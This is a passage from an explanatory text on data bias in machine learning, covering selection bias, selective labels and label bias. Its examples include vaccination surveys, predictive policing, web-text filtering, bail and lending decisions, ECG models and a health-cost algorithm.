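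Studies elsewhere found similar or larger errors. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared a version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, with a designed survey of 2,700. The average error was 37 percent for the Facebook survey and 14 percent for the designed one. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points, with most of the estimates too high.

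### Police records and feedback

In the vaccination surveys, *R* depended largely on who answered. In police records, *R* depends on where officers go, because many offenses enter the data only if an officer is there to see them. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) uses this as an example of selection that depends on a person's features and neighborhood. If the police use a model trained on those records to plan patrols, the model's predictions influence which offenses enter the next dataset.

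*To Predict and Serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, compares 2010 police records of drug offenses in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city. Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland, but recorded offenses were concentrated in a few neighborhoods, where mostly non-white and low-income people lived. In a simulation, Lum and Isaac then applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts, to the police records. Patrols following its forecasts would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey indicated that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

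To add feedback, they assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded offenses in targeted places by 20 percent. The algorithm then assigned those places an ever higher risk. They simulated one kind of offense in one city, and the benchmark was an estimate from a survey, which can have its own selection bias and false answers.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), used an urn to model how predictive policing can skew its own data. For example, the urn might start with 60 red balls for past incidents in neighborhood A and 40 blue balls for neighborhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighborhood and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same color. If a patrol is equally likely to discover a crime in either place, the correct split is 50 to 50, but neighborhood A gains balls faster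 because it gets more patrols. On average, its share stays at 60 percent however long the process runs. If crime is even slightly more common in one neighborhood, that neighborhood's share eventually approaches 100 percent.

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction in which the police add a ball for a discovered crime only with a probability equal to the other neighborhood's current share of the urn. At the start, they would add a ball for 40 percent of discoveries in A and 60 percent of those in B. This cancels the effect of unequal patrols, and the urn moves toward the true ratio of crime rates. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback because they enter the records without a patrol, but Ensign and colleagues found that they do not remove it.

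There is less evidence from the field. In 2018, P. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues reported a randomized trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. This is evidence against the claim that the algorithm made racial bias in arrests worse during the trial. It doesn't show that either set of arrests matched the true pattern of crime, because both came from directed patrols. The same problem affects fraud investigations, including those by Dutch agencies, because investigators find fraud only in the files they open.

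### Whose writing passes a quality filter

Large language models learn from text, much of it from the web, so selection applies to pages. Developers filter the text they collect for language, offensive content and quality, and discard most of it. In effect, a filter sets *R* for each page, and its value can depend on who wrote the page or whom it is about.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of English web pages. Its developers had removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words. Using a statistical model to infer dialect, Dodge and colleagues estimated that this rule removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 percent of those in white-aligned English. The rule was also more likely to remove pages that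 mentioned sexual orientations such as gay and lesbian. When the researchers grouped a sample of the removed pages by topic, only about 31 percent fell into groups with largely sexual content.

Filters that score quality can have a similar effect without a word list. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which favors pages that resemble reference sources such as Wikipedia and books. They applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores did not line up with factual reliability or literary acclaim, so a developer could not defend the preference on those grounds.

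In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Nicholas Deas and colleagues looked for African American Language in 12 open, mainly English training collections. It was underrepresented in all of them compared with the US population, and in one it made up 0.007 percent of documents. Most of the automated filters they tested were more likely to keep texts in white mainstream English than texts in African American Language. But more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 were potentially inappropriate for a model to imitate and could reinforce stereotypes. Relaxing the filters would therefore add more African American Language texts without ensuring that they represented the community well.

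### Reweighting to population totals

The usual correction for selection bias is to give more weight to people who were less likely to enter the dataset. Each person's weight is the overall inclusion rate divided by the inclusion rate for people with the same features:

weight = P(*R* = 1) / P(*R* = 1 | *x*)

In the health-app example, the dataset included half of the population, with 80 percent of people under 60 and 20 percent of older people. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger people and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older people. The 400 younger people then count as 250, and so do the 100 older people. The weighted number of ill people is 40 × 0.625 + 30 × 2.5 = 100 out of 500, or 20 percent, which is the true rate.

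A learning algorithm can use the same weights by multiplying each person's penalty in the training sum by that person's weight. Zadrozny proved that a model's expected weighted penalty on the biased sample then equals its expected penalty in the whole population, provided that everyone has some chance of inclusion and that, among people with the same features, inclusion does not depend on the outcome. The institution does not need to know the missing people's outcomes. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) describes how to estimate the weights by comparing the dataset with an unlabeled sample from the target population. Census totals for the relevant features can replace that sample.

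Weighting cannot correct for a group that had no chance of inclusion, because the data contain no members of that group to weight. A dataset with no one over 85 cannot show how illness affects people of that age, and any prediction for them assumes that they resemble the people it does include. Weighting can also be unreliable when the chance of inclusion is very small. If a group's chance is 1 in 1,000, each included member is weighted to stand for 1,000 people, so one unusual case can distort the result. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, warn that such weights can make learning highly variable. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites evidence that the errors can become excessively large when selection bias is strong.

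Even moderate weights reduce the effective size of a sample. A standard formula for this size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the health app this gives 500²/781, so the 500 weighted records are about as informative as 320 unweighted ones. Errors in the weights can also change the model's performance. For a broad class of learning methods, Cortes and colleagues proved a limit on this change, which grows with the distance between the estimated and the correct weights.

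Choosing features for the weights is also difficult, and including every available one can make the result worse. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, studied changes in sexual identity in a Stockholm health cohort with some missing answers. Their analysis indicated that income should be left out of the correction, and including it pulled the estimated effects toward zero. This problem can arise when a feature shares one hidden cause with the outcome and another with missingness. Suppose schooling affects both income and the outcome, while health affects both income and whether people answer. Among people with the same income, those in poor health will tend to have more schooling, so correcting for income creates a new link between answering and the outcome. Mathur and colleagues recommend using fully recorded features that causally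 affect the outcome or whether it is missing.

Weighting on features fails when inclusion depends on the outcome. When ill people avoid the health app, weighting by age raises the estimated illness rate only from 7.7 to 8.0 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent. The vaccination surveys had this kind of problem. Household Pulse weighted by race and education but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May 2021. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of Axios–Ipsos using only age and gender, two of the variables in Delphi–Facebook's weights. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi–Facebook in the same period, so the weights could not explain most of the difference between the two surveys.

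Outside information about the outcome can help correct selection bias. From June 2021, the AP–NORC survey weighted its respondents to match the CDC's vaccination counts, which made its vaccination figure correct by construction. Its other estimates could still be wrong if vaccinated people who responded differed from vaccinated people who did not. In the health-app example, knowing the true overall rate of 20 percent would be enough to calculate the correct rate in each age group, because inclusion depends only on illness. If inclusion also depended on age, the service would need the true rate for each age group.

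## Selective labels: outcomes known only for people an earlier decision let through

Selective labels exist only for people who received a particular earlier decision. A health app leaves some people out of its data altogether, whereas a bank's archive may include every applicant but show repayment only for those who received a loan. Similarly, courts learn whether defendants return for trial only if a judge released them, and hospitals learn whether patients have a disease only if a doctor ordered a test. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) described this problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

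Let *D* be 1 if the decision let a person through, for example by granting a loan, release or a test, and 0 otherwise. A bank wants to know P(*y* = 1 | *x*), the probability that an applicant with features *x* will default. Its archive shows only P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *D* = 1), the probability among applicants who received a loan. The two probabilities can be far apart because the person who made the decision was usually trying to predict the same outcome as the model, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*.

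Fairness measures that use labels have the same weakness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a lender that accepts equally qualified people from each group. The lender's records would show no gap in qualification between the groups among borrowers, even if there were a large gap among applicants.

Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s under the name verification bias. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a quick test flags 70 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors then order a definitive biopsy for everyone the test flagged but for only a tenth of the others. The biopsies find 73 ill patients, 70 of whom the test had flagged, so the test seems to catch 96 percent of cases when it really catches 70 percent. It also seems to flag 53 percent of healthy patients when it really flags 10 percent.

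### Accurate for borrowers, wrong for everyone else

Selective labels do the most damage when the decision-maker used information that is not in the data. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The bank records only their incomes, but its loan officer also talks to each applicant and judges how careful they are with money.

| Applicants | Number | Would default | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
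| High income | 500 | 50 (10%) | Approves all |
| Low income, seem careful | 100 | 5 (5%) | Approves all |
| Low income, seem careless | 400 | 160 (40%) | Rejects all |

A model trained on the 600 loans predicts a default risk of 10 percent for people with high incomes and 5 percent for people with low incomes. Both figures are right for borrowers, and a test on held-back loans would confirm them. But 165 of the 500 low-income applicants, or 33 percent, would default if all of them received loans, so the model ranks the two income groups in the wrong order. Its AUC is 0.54 among borrowers but 0.33, worse than chance, among all applicants.

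If the bank replaced the officer with the model and approved everyone with a predicted risk of 10 percent or less, it would lend to 400 more people. It would expect 20 of them to default, but 160 would. If the officer had instead picked 100 low-income applicants by lottery, about 33 would have defaulted and the model would have learned roughly the right rate.

### Comparing a model with judges

The same gap in the data makes it hard to tell whether a model would make better bail decisions than a judge. If the model would release someone the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method that uses differences between judges to avoid guessing at these outcomes.

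Suppose that a court assigns cases at random, so that a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 63 fail to return to court. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 108 fail to return. Contraction then works as follows:

1. Train a model on other cases to predict who will fail to return.
2. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows what each of them did.
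3. Rank the 900 by the model's predicted risk.
4. Remove the 200 with the highest risk, as if the model had jailed them. This leaves 700, the number that the strict judge released.
5. Count the people among the remaining 700 who failed to return.

If 58 of the 200 removed defendants had failed to return, the model would be left with 50 failures, which is better than the strict judge's 63.

The comparison depends on random assignment, because otherwise the strict judge might have seen riskier people. Contraction also cannot test a model that would release any of the 100 defendants the lenient judge jailed, so it evaluates the lenient judge and the model together. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that clarify and improve on the heuristics in current use.

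Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In a simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk cut crime, defined as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes of jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. The model also did better than the stricter judges under contraction, which does not need these estimates.

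Later studies also found fault with judges' predictions, though not with every judge's. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

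### Counting untested patients as healthy

Developers of medical models often fill in missing outcomes, which makes selective labels harder to notice. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines the common practice of giving a negative label to every patient without a test result. Many models for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, define the illness by laboratory results, so untested patients count as healthy. Developers accept this because a model trained only on tested patients might be valid only for the small share of patients who get tested.

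Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients in each of two groups are ill, and that the test is always right. Doctors test 160 of the ill patients in group A but only 100 in group B. If untested patients count as healthy, the recorded illness rate is 16 percent in group A and 10 percent in group B. Counting them as healthy turns selection bias into label bias, because group B gets more false negative labels.

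Chang and colleagues distinguish disparate censorship, which is any difference between groups in the share of patients who get a test, from undertesting, which is a difference in testing between patients at the same level of risk. Disparate censorship can occur without undertesting, since doctors may test group B less often because fewer of its members are at risk. Equal testing rates can hide undertesting if group B is at higher risk and should get more tests. Chang and colleagues cite lower rates of colon cancer screening for black patients and biases in heart examinations for women as real examples of disparate censorship.

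Undertesting does not always make a model worse for one group than for another. If the groups have the same features and the same risk at each value of those features, the model cannot tell them apart. In the example, it would learn an illness rate of 13 percent for both groups, which is too low by the same amount for each. Chang and colleagues prove that the model then has the same AUC for both groups. They also prove, for a simplified case in which the features fully determine who is ill, that no gap arises if doctors undertest only the lower-risk group.

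Real patients rarely fit these conditions. Proxy features can reveal a patient's group, and the same symptoms can mean different things in different groups, as with heart attacks in women and men. A model may then underestimate the undertested group's risk, and doctors who rely on it will order even fewer tests for that group. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a correction based on expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating unknown values and refitting a model to them.

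### When prejudice makes a group look safer

In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020), Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth showed that selective labels can cause a model trained on a prejudiced official's cases to reverse the official's prejudice instead of copying it. They called this effect bias reversal.

Suppose that two groups each have 300 loan applicants, and that all the applicants look alike on paper. The loan officer can tell that, in each group, 100 have a 5 percent risk of default, 100 have a 15 percent risk and 100 have a 25 percent risk. The officer lends to people in group A with a risk of up to 15 percent but, out of prejudice, to people in group B only if their risk is 5 percent. The default rate among borrowers is therefore 10 percent in group A and 5 percent in group B. A model trained on these borrowers that uses group membership, or a proxy for it, will predict a lower risk for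 group B applicants and so favor them, although the true rate is 15 percent in both groups.

The result depends on the label and on how the officer chose borrowers. A model trained to predict the officer's approvals instead of repayment would learn rates of 67 percent for group A and 33 percent for group B and would inherit the prejudice, much as the program at St George's did. If the officer had picked borrowers from group B at random, 15 percent of them would have defaulted, and group B would have looked riskier than group A. An auditor who knows only that past decisions were prejudiced therefore cannot tell which group a model will favor.

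### Heart disease that an ECG cannot show

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) found that selective testing can reverse a model's ranking of patients even without any prejudice. The study looked at models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. To confirm the syndrome, doctors have to examine the heart's arteries through a thin tube, a procedure called catheterization. Some forms of the syndrome produce clear signs on an ECG, but others can occur when the ECG looks normal.

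A patient with a normal ECG usually gets catheterization only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 1,000 have abnormal ones. In each group, 10 percent have a form of the disease that does not affect the ECG. Another 30 percent of the patients with abnormal ECGs have a form that does. Doctors catheterize 90 percent of the patients with abnormal ECGs, whether or not they are ill. Among patients with normal ECGs, they catheterize 80 percent of the ill and 10 percent of the rest.

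| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, all patients | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Ill, tested patients | 80 of 170 (47%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| Ill, untested patients | 20 of 830 (2%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG is the more dangerous sign. This is collider bias, a false association that appears when an analyst looks only at people selected by two separate factors, in this case the ECG and the doctor's other information.

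Schubert and colleagues derive the size of the effect from Bayes' rule. Take all patients with a given ECG, and let *π* be the share who have the undetectable form of the disease. Let *a* be the chance of a test for patients who have that form and *b* the chance for those who do not. Then:

odds of undetectable disease among tested patients = *π*/(1 − *π*) × *a*/*b*

For the normal ECGs, the odds are (0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.1) = 0.89, or a probability of 47 percent. Among untested patients, the factor *a*/*b* becomes (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), which lowers the odds.

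In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues made 70 percent of cases undetectable and gradually changed the testing policy from random to fully targeted. They gave the model the true risk among tested patients. Its AUC among untested patients still fell below 0.5 when the policy was about 60 percent of the way to fully targeted, and it dropped to 0.38 under fully targeted testing. Neither selective testing nor undetectable cases alone pushed the AUC below 0.5.

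They then used two datasets of real patients. The Nightingale dataset comes from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital and covers 2,437 visits that led to catheterization within ten days and 65,854 that led to neither catheterization nor a stress test. The Chongqing dataset contains 19,955 ECGs from 18,909 patients at a Chinese hospital. All these patients had X-ray imaging of their arteries, so the dataset has a separate label for each form of the disease.

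Schubert and colleagues took three models that others had pretrained on ECGs and trained them further on the catheterized Nightingale patients. The label was whether the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among catheterized patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries, so the researchers checked whether the models could predict major cardiac events in those patients within 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

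These two ranges refer to different outcomes, so the drop does not come only from the change of patients. Some blockages do not cause a cardiac event within 30 days, and some events have other causes. The results by form of disease are more informative because Schubert and colleagues changed only the training label, not the patients or the outcome. They trained these models in Chongqing and applied them to the untested Nightingale patients.

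| Training label | AUC for that label, Chongqing | AUC for 30-day events, untested Nightingale patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery (OMI) | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina, with no detectable damage to heart muscle | 0.618 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |

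Among untested patients, 34.3 percent of the tenth with the lowest scores from the unstable angina model had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7 percent of the tenth with the highest scores. With the model for blocked arteries, the rate rose from 2.7 percent in the lowest-scoring tenth to 30.5 percent in the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome seems to have learned both patterns, since events were most common among patients with very low or very high scores.

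Most of these results fit the proposed mechanism, but two do not. Schubert and colleagues had said that NSTEMI, like unstable angina, may be harder to recognize from an ECG, yet the NSTEMI model still worked on untested patients. The unstable angina model also failed among catheterized patients, predicting 30-day events worse than chance (AUC 0.402). This may be because some of the Chongqing patients without unstable angina had heart attacks instead. A model could separate the two groups by giving low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack, even though those patients are especially likely to have a serious event.

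### Correcting for hidden outcomes

Inverse-probability weights, which correct other kinds of selection bias, work here only if the decision-maker had no relevant information beyond the recorded features. In the loan example, each of the 100 low-income borrowers would represent five applicants, but the estimated default rate would stay at 5 percent because careful borrowers would still represent careless ones. Schubert and colleagues got the same result in their simulation. Weights based on the model's input left the AUC at 0.378, while weights that also used the doctors' hidden information raised it to 0.638. Training only on detectable cases worked equally well for ranking, but it requires labels that separate the forms of disease.

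Weighting also requires that everyone had some chance of inclusion, which is rarely a reasonable assumption with selective labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the easiest cases to reject never appear among the labeled ones. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

**Heckman correction.** In *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979), the economist James Heckman allowed for hidden information by modeling the decision and the outcome together. An analyst first uses all applicants, including rejected ones, to estimate how the decision depended on their recorded characteristics *z*. The analyst then adds a correction term to the regression for the outcome:

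E[*y* | *x*, *D* = 1] = *xβ* + *ρσ* × *φ*(*zγ*)/Φ(*zγ*)

Here *zγ* is the applicant's score in the model of the decision, and *φ* and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. The correlation between the parts of the decision and the outcome that the recorded features do not explain is *ρ*, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome's unexplained part. The correction is largest for people who received a loan despite a low score, because the officer probably saw something in their favor.

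The method assumes that the unexplained parts of the decision and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution. In practice, it also needs a variable that affects the decision but not the outcome, such as which loan officer handled the application. Without one, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption of joint normality.

**Reject inference** is lenders' name for methods that assign outcomes to rejected applicants. In a simple version, a lender trains a model on past borrowers, uses it to predict what the rejected applicants would have done, and trains a new model on everyone. This assumes that rejected applicants behave like borrowers with the same features. In the loan example, the 400 rejected applicants would get a predicted default rate of 5 percent, and the new model would repeat the mistake. A lender can assume a higher rate for rejected applicants but cannot tell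 from the archive how much higher it should be.

Better evidence can come from credit bureaus, which may know how rejected applicants repaid other loans, or from approving some risky applicants at random. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, calculated how lenient a lender should be in the simplified case where it cannot tell applicants apart. If the lender values early returns more than later ones, it should start out lenient, become stricter as results come in, and stop lending altogether if the results are bad enough, even though it would then never find out whether it had just been unlucky. A lender that cares only about its average return over an unlimited future should always approve some applicants.

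De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' decisions as labels in cases where experts almost always decide the same way. They tested this on 83,311 reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Staff choose which reports to investigate, and the outcome, whether a child was living outside the home within two years of the call, is known only for investigated reports. The method labeled a report negative if it had less than a 5 percent chance of investigation. This made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because staff dismissed few reports that consistently. It helped much more on partly artificial data in which consistent dismissals were always correct.

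The method assumes that experts who agree are right. A later version, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), warns that experts may also agree because they share a bias, which the observed data alone generally cannot rule out.

Experts can also estimate hidden outcomes one case at a time. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they do not expect to recover, and once the patient dies, no one can tell whether the doctors were right. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients, of whom 1,429 had outcomes that were unknown for this or a similar reason. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery with continued treatment. Models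 with similar AUCs for patients with known outcomes could differ substantially in their predictions for the others. Bringing those predictions closer to the experts' estimates generally made the model less accurate for patients with known outcomes.

**Differences between decision-makers.** Suppose a court assigns 100 similar defendants to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 commit an offense, or 10 percent. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 12 commit an offense, or 15 percent. Extending a straight line through these two rates to an imaginary judge who releases everyone gives an offense rate of 20 percent for all defendants. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used this kind of extrapolation in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022).

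Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated average risk separately for black and white defendants in New York City. They concluded that differences in risk left about two-thirds of the gap in release rates unexplained. Their method requires random assignment of defendants to judges and the right shape for the trend. That shape is hard to check if no real judge releases everyone.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning one that changes who is released but has no other connection to the outcome. With two judges, their formula divides the additional offenses by the additional releases, which gives 6/20, or 30 percent. This is higher than 20 percent because the formula treats the 20 additional people as typical of all 100. More exactly, it assumes a defendant's hidden risk is unrelated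 to how much a lenient judge raises the chance of release. That may not hold, because judges are more likely to disagree about borderline defendants, and Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong.

**Bounds.** An analyst who rejects all these assumptions can still calculate the range of answers that the hidden outcomes allow. With the lenient judge, at least 12 of the 100 defendants would commit an offense if released. If all 20 jailed defendants would too, the total would be 32, so the true rate is between 12 and 32 percent. The range can be too wide to be useful. In the loan example, the default rate among low-income applicants could be anywhere from 1 to 81 percent.

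Bounds can sometimes answer a practical question even when they leave the exact rate unknown. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure an algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups and by the gap between the groups' selection rates. They make no assumption about how people came to have labels. They call an algorithm efficient if no alternative could improve one of these measures without worsening another, and they test whether any possible set of hidden outcomes would make the current algorithm efficient. If none would, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes are.

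*Hidden Tails* (2026) develops bounds on the average loss in the worst cases, which matters to a lender that can absorb ordinary defaults but not a few very large ones. It also gives a method for choosing which missing outcomes to collect first, based on how much each would narrow the bounds relative to the cost of collecting it.

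## Label bias: when the recorded outcome is not the intended one

Even when a dataset has a label for everyone in the target population, the labels can be wrong. Let *u* be the intended outcome, which is often unobserved, and let *y* be the recorded label. When both are yes-or-no values, label bias means the error rate P(*y* ≠ *u* | *u*) differs between groups.

The clinic's records had this kind of bias when doctors missed 15 ill patients in group B and none in group A. Equal error rates are not label bias, but they can still distort a comparison. If the true illness rates are 50 and 30 percent, and doctors miss a fifth of the cases in both groups, the recorded gap is 16 points instead of 20.

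Random error averages out in a larger dataset, but label bias, such as that in the hiring ratings, does not. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) illustrate this with height in *Measurement and Fairness*. Readings from a ruler scatter around a person's true height, so the average of many readings approaches it. But on dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by larger amounts.

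Errors that vary by group can also affect features. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can alter the reading. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeters with blood tests in hospital patients. Among patients with readings of 92 to 96 percent, the blood test showed a level below 88 percent in about 12 percent of Black patients and 4 percent of white patients. If the reading is a feature and the label comes from the blood test, a model can learn that the same reading means different things in different groups, provided it has some information about group membership. If the reading itself defines who was short of oxygen, the error becomes label bias, and nothing in the training data can correct it.

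### Construct validity

Social scientists call illness, teaching ability and the risk of reoffending constructs, meaning abstract qualities that people have to infer from things they can observe. Any such inference rests on assumptions. A hospital that uses cost as its label for illness assumes that equally ill patients cost the same to treat, even if no one there has considered it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct its users care about. It differs from reliability, which means giving similar results when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. That measure was unreliable, but a reliable measure can still be invalid. For example, an insurer can measure the cost of care to the cent, but cost may still be a poor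 measure of illness.

Jacobs and Wallach bring together seven aspects of construct validity from political science, education and psychology. In their account, validity is a matter of degree and needs several kinds of evidence.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Sicker patients generally do cost more |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests leave out unsolved crimes and include false arrests |
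| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Two risk scores that both rely on arrests may agree even if arrests are a poor measure of crime |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Cost also reflects access to care |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | Patients with equal predicted costs should be about equally healthy |
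| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know about the construct? | A measure of social status should show that people of lower status have worse health |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A cost label can divert care from patients who need it |

### Five sources of error in a proxy label

Labels can also depart from the intended outcome because of earlier decisions. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use causal diagrams, which show variables as points and causes as arrows, to separate five sources of error in the proxy labels of models that support human decisions. They can all occur in a school that wants to predict which students would fail without tutoring:

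| Source | What goes wrong at the school |
|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The school wants to know who has learned the material but records only exam results |
| Intervention effects | Tutoring helped some students pass, so they look as if they had never been at risk |
| Selective labels | Nobody knows how the tutored students would have done without tutoring |
| Selection bias | Teachers offered tutoring more often to some groups, so the records of untutored students underrepresent those groups |
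| Confounding | Teachers noticed problems at home that affected both who got tutoring and who passed, but did not record them |

Outcome measurement error can occur in any dataset, even when decisions don't affect the outcome. The other four arise because the decision changes the outcome or determines which outcome people can see.

An intervention can create label bias even if every exam mark is correct. Suppose 60 of the 100 students in each of two groups would fail without help. The school tutors everyone in group A, and only 20 of them fail. A model trained on the results will rate group A as low-risk, and a school that relies on it may withdraw the tutoring that kept those students from failing.

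Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into a measurement step, in which developers choose a label to stand for the intended outcome, and a prediction step, in which the model learns to predict that label. A test set checks only the prediction step. To examine the measurement step, they recommend several methods, including the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed for child welfare. Developers imagine a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and list the concerns that remain. In health care, a model that perfectly predicted each patient's costs for the next year would still rank an ill patient who cannot get to a clinic below a healthier one who can.

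### Cost as a proxy for illness

The best-known measurement of label bias comes from a study of a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the algorithm's inputs, predictions and training objective, as well as data on the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get such access.

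The data came from a large academic hospital and covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of them insured. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

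Obermeyer and colleagues first checked the score against cost, the label it was supposed to predict, and found it well calibrated for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later incurred average costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

They then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same score.

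The difference arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average, or $1,144 less when the comparison held the particular conditions constant. They had fewer specialist visits and operations but more emergency visits and dialysis. As possible explanations, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance, and that discrimination or mistrust can reduce the care that Black patients receive or accept.

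To show how the bias affected enrollment, they simulated a program without the health gap. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

These two figures are the share of patients above the threshold who are Black. People often misread them as the share of Black patients who would receive help, partly because the paper's abstract is ambiguous. If 3 percent of patients are above the threshold, the share of the hospital's Black patients who are above it rises from about 4 percent to about 12 percent. The simulation used patients' actual health in the following year, which no model can know in advance, so 46.5 percent is not a forecast of what a better label would achieve.

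A separate experiment gives a more realistic idea of that. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their label. They trained each model on two-thirds of their data, again leaving out race, and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

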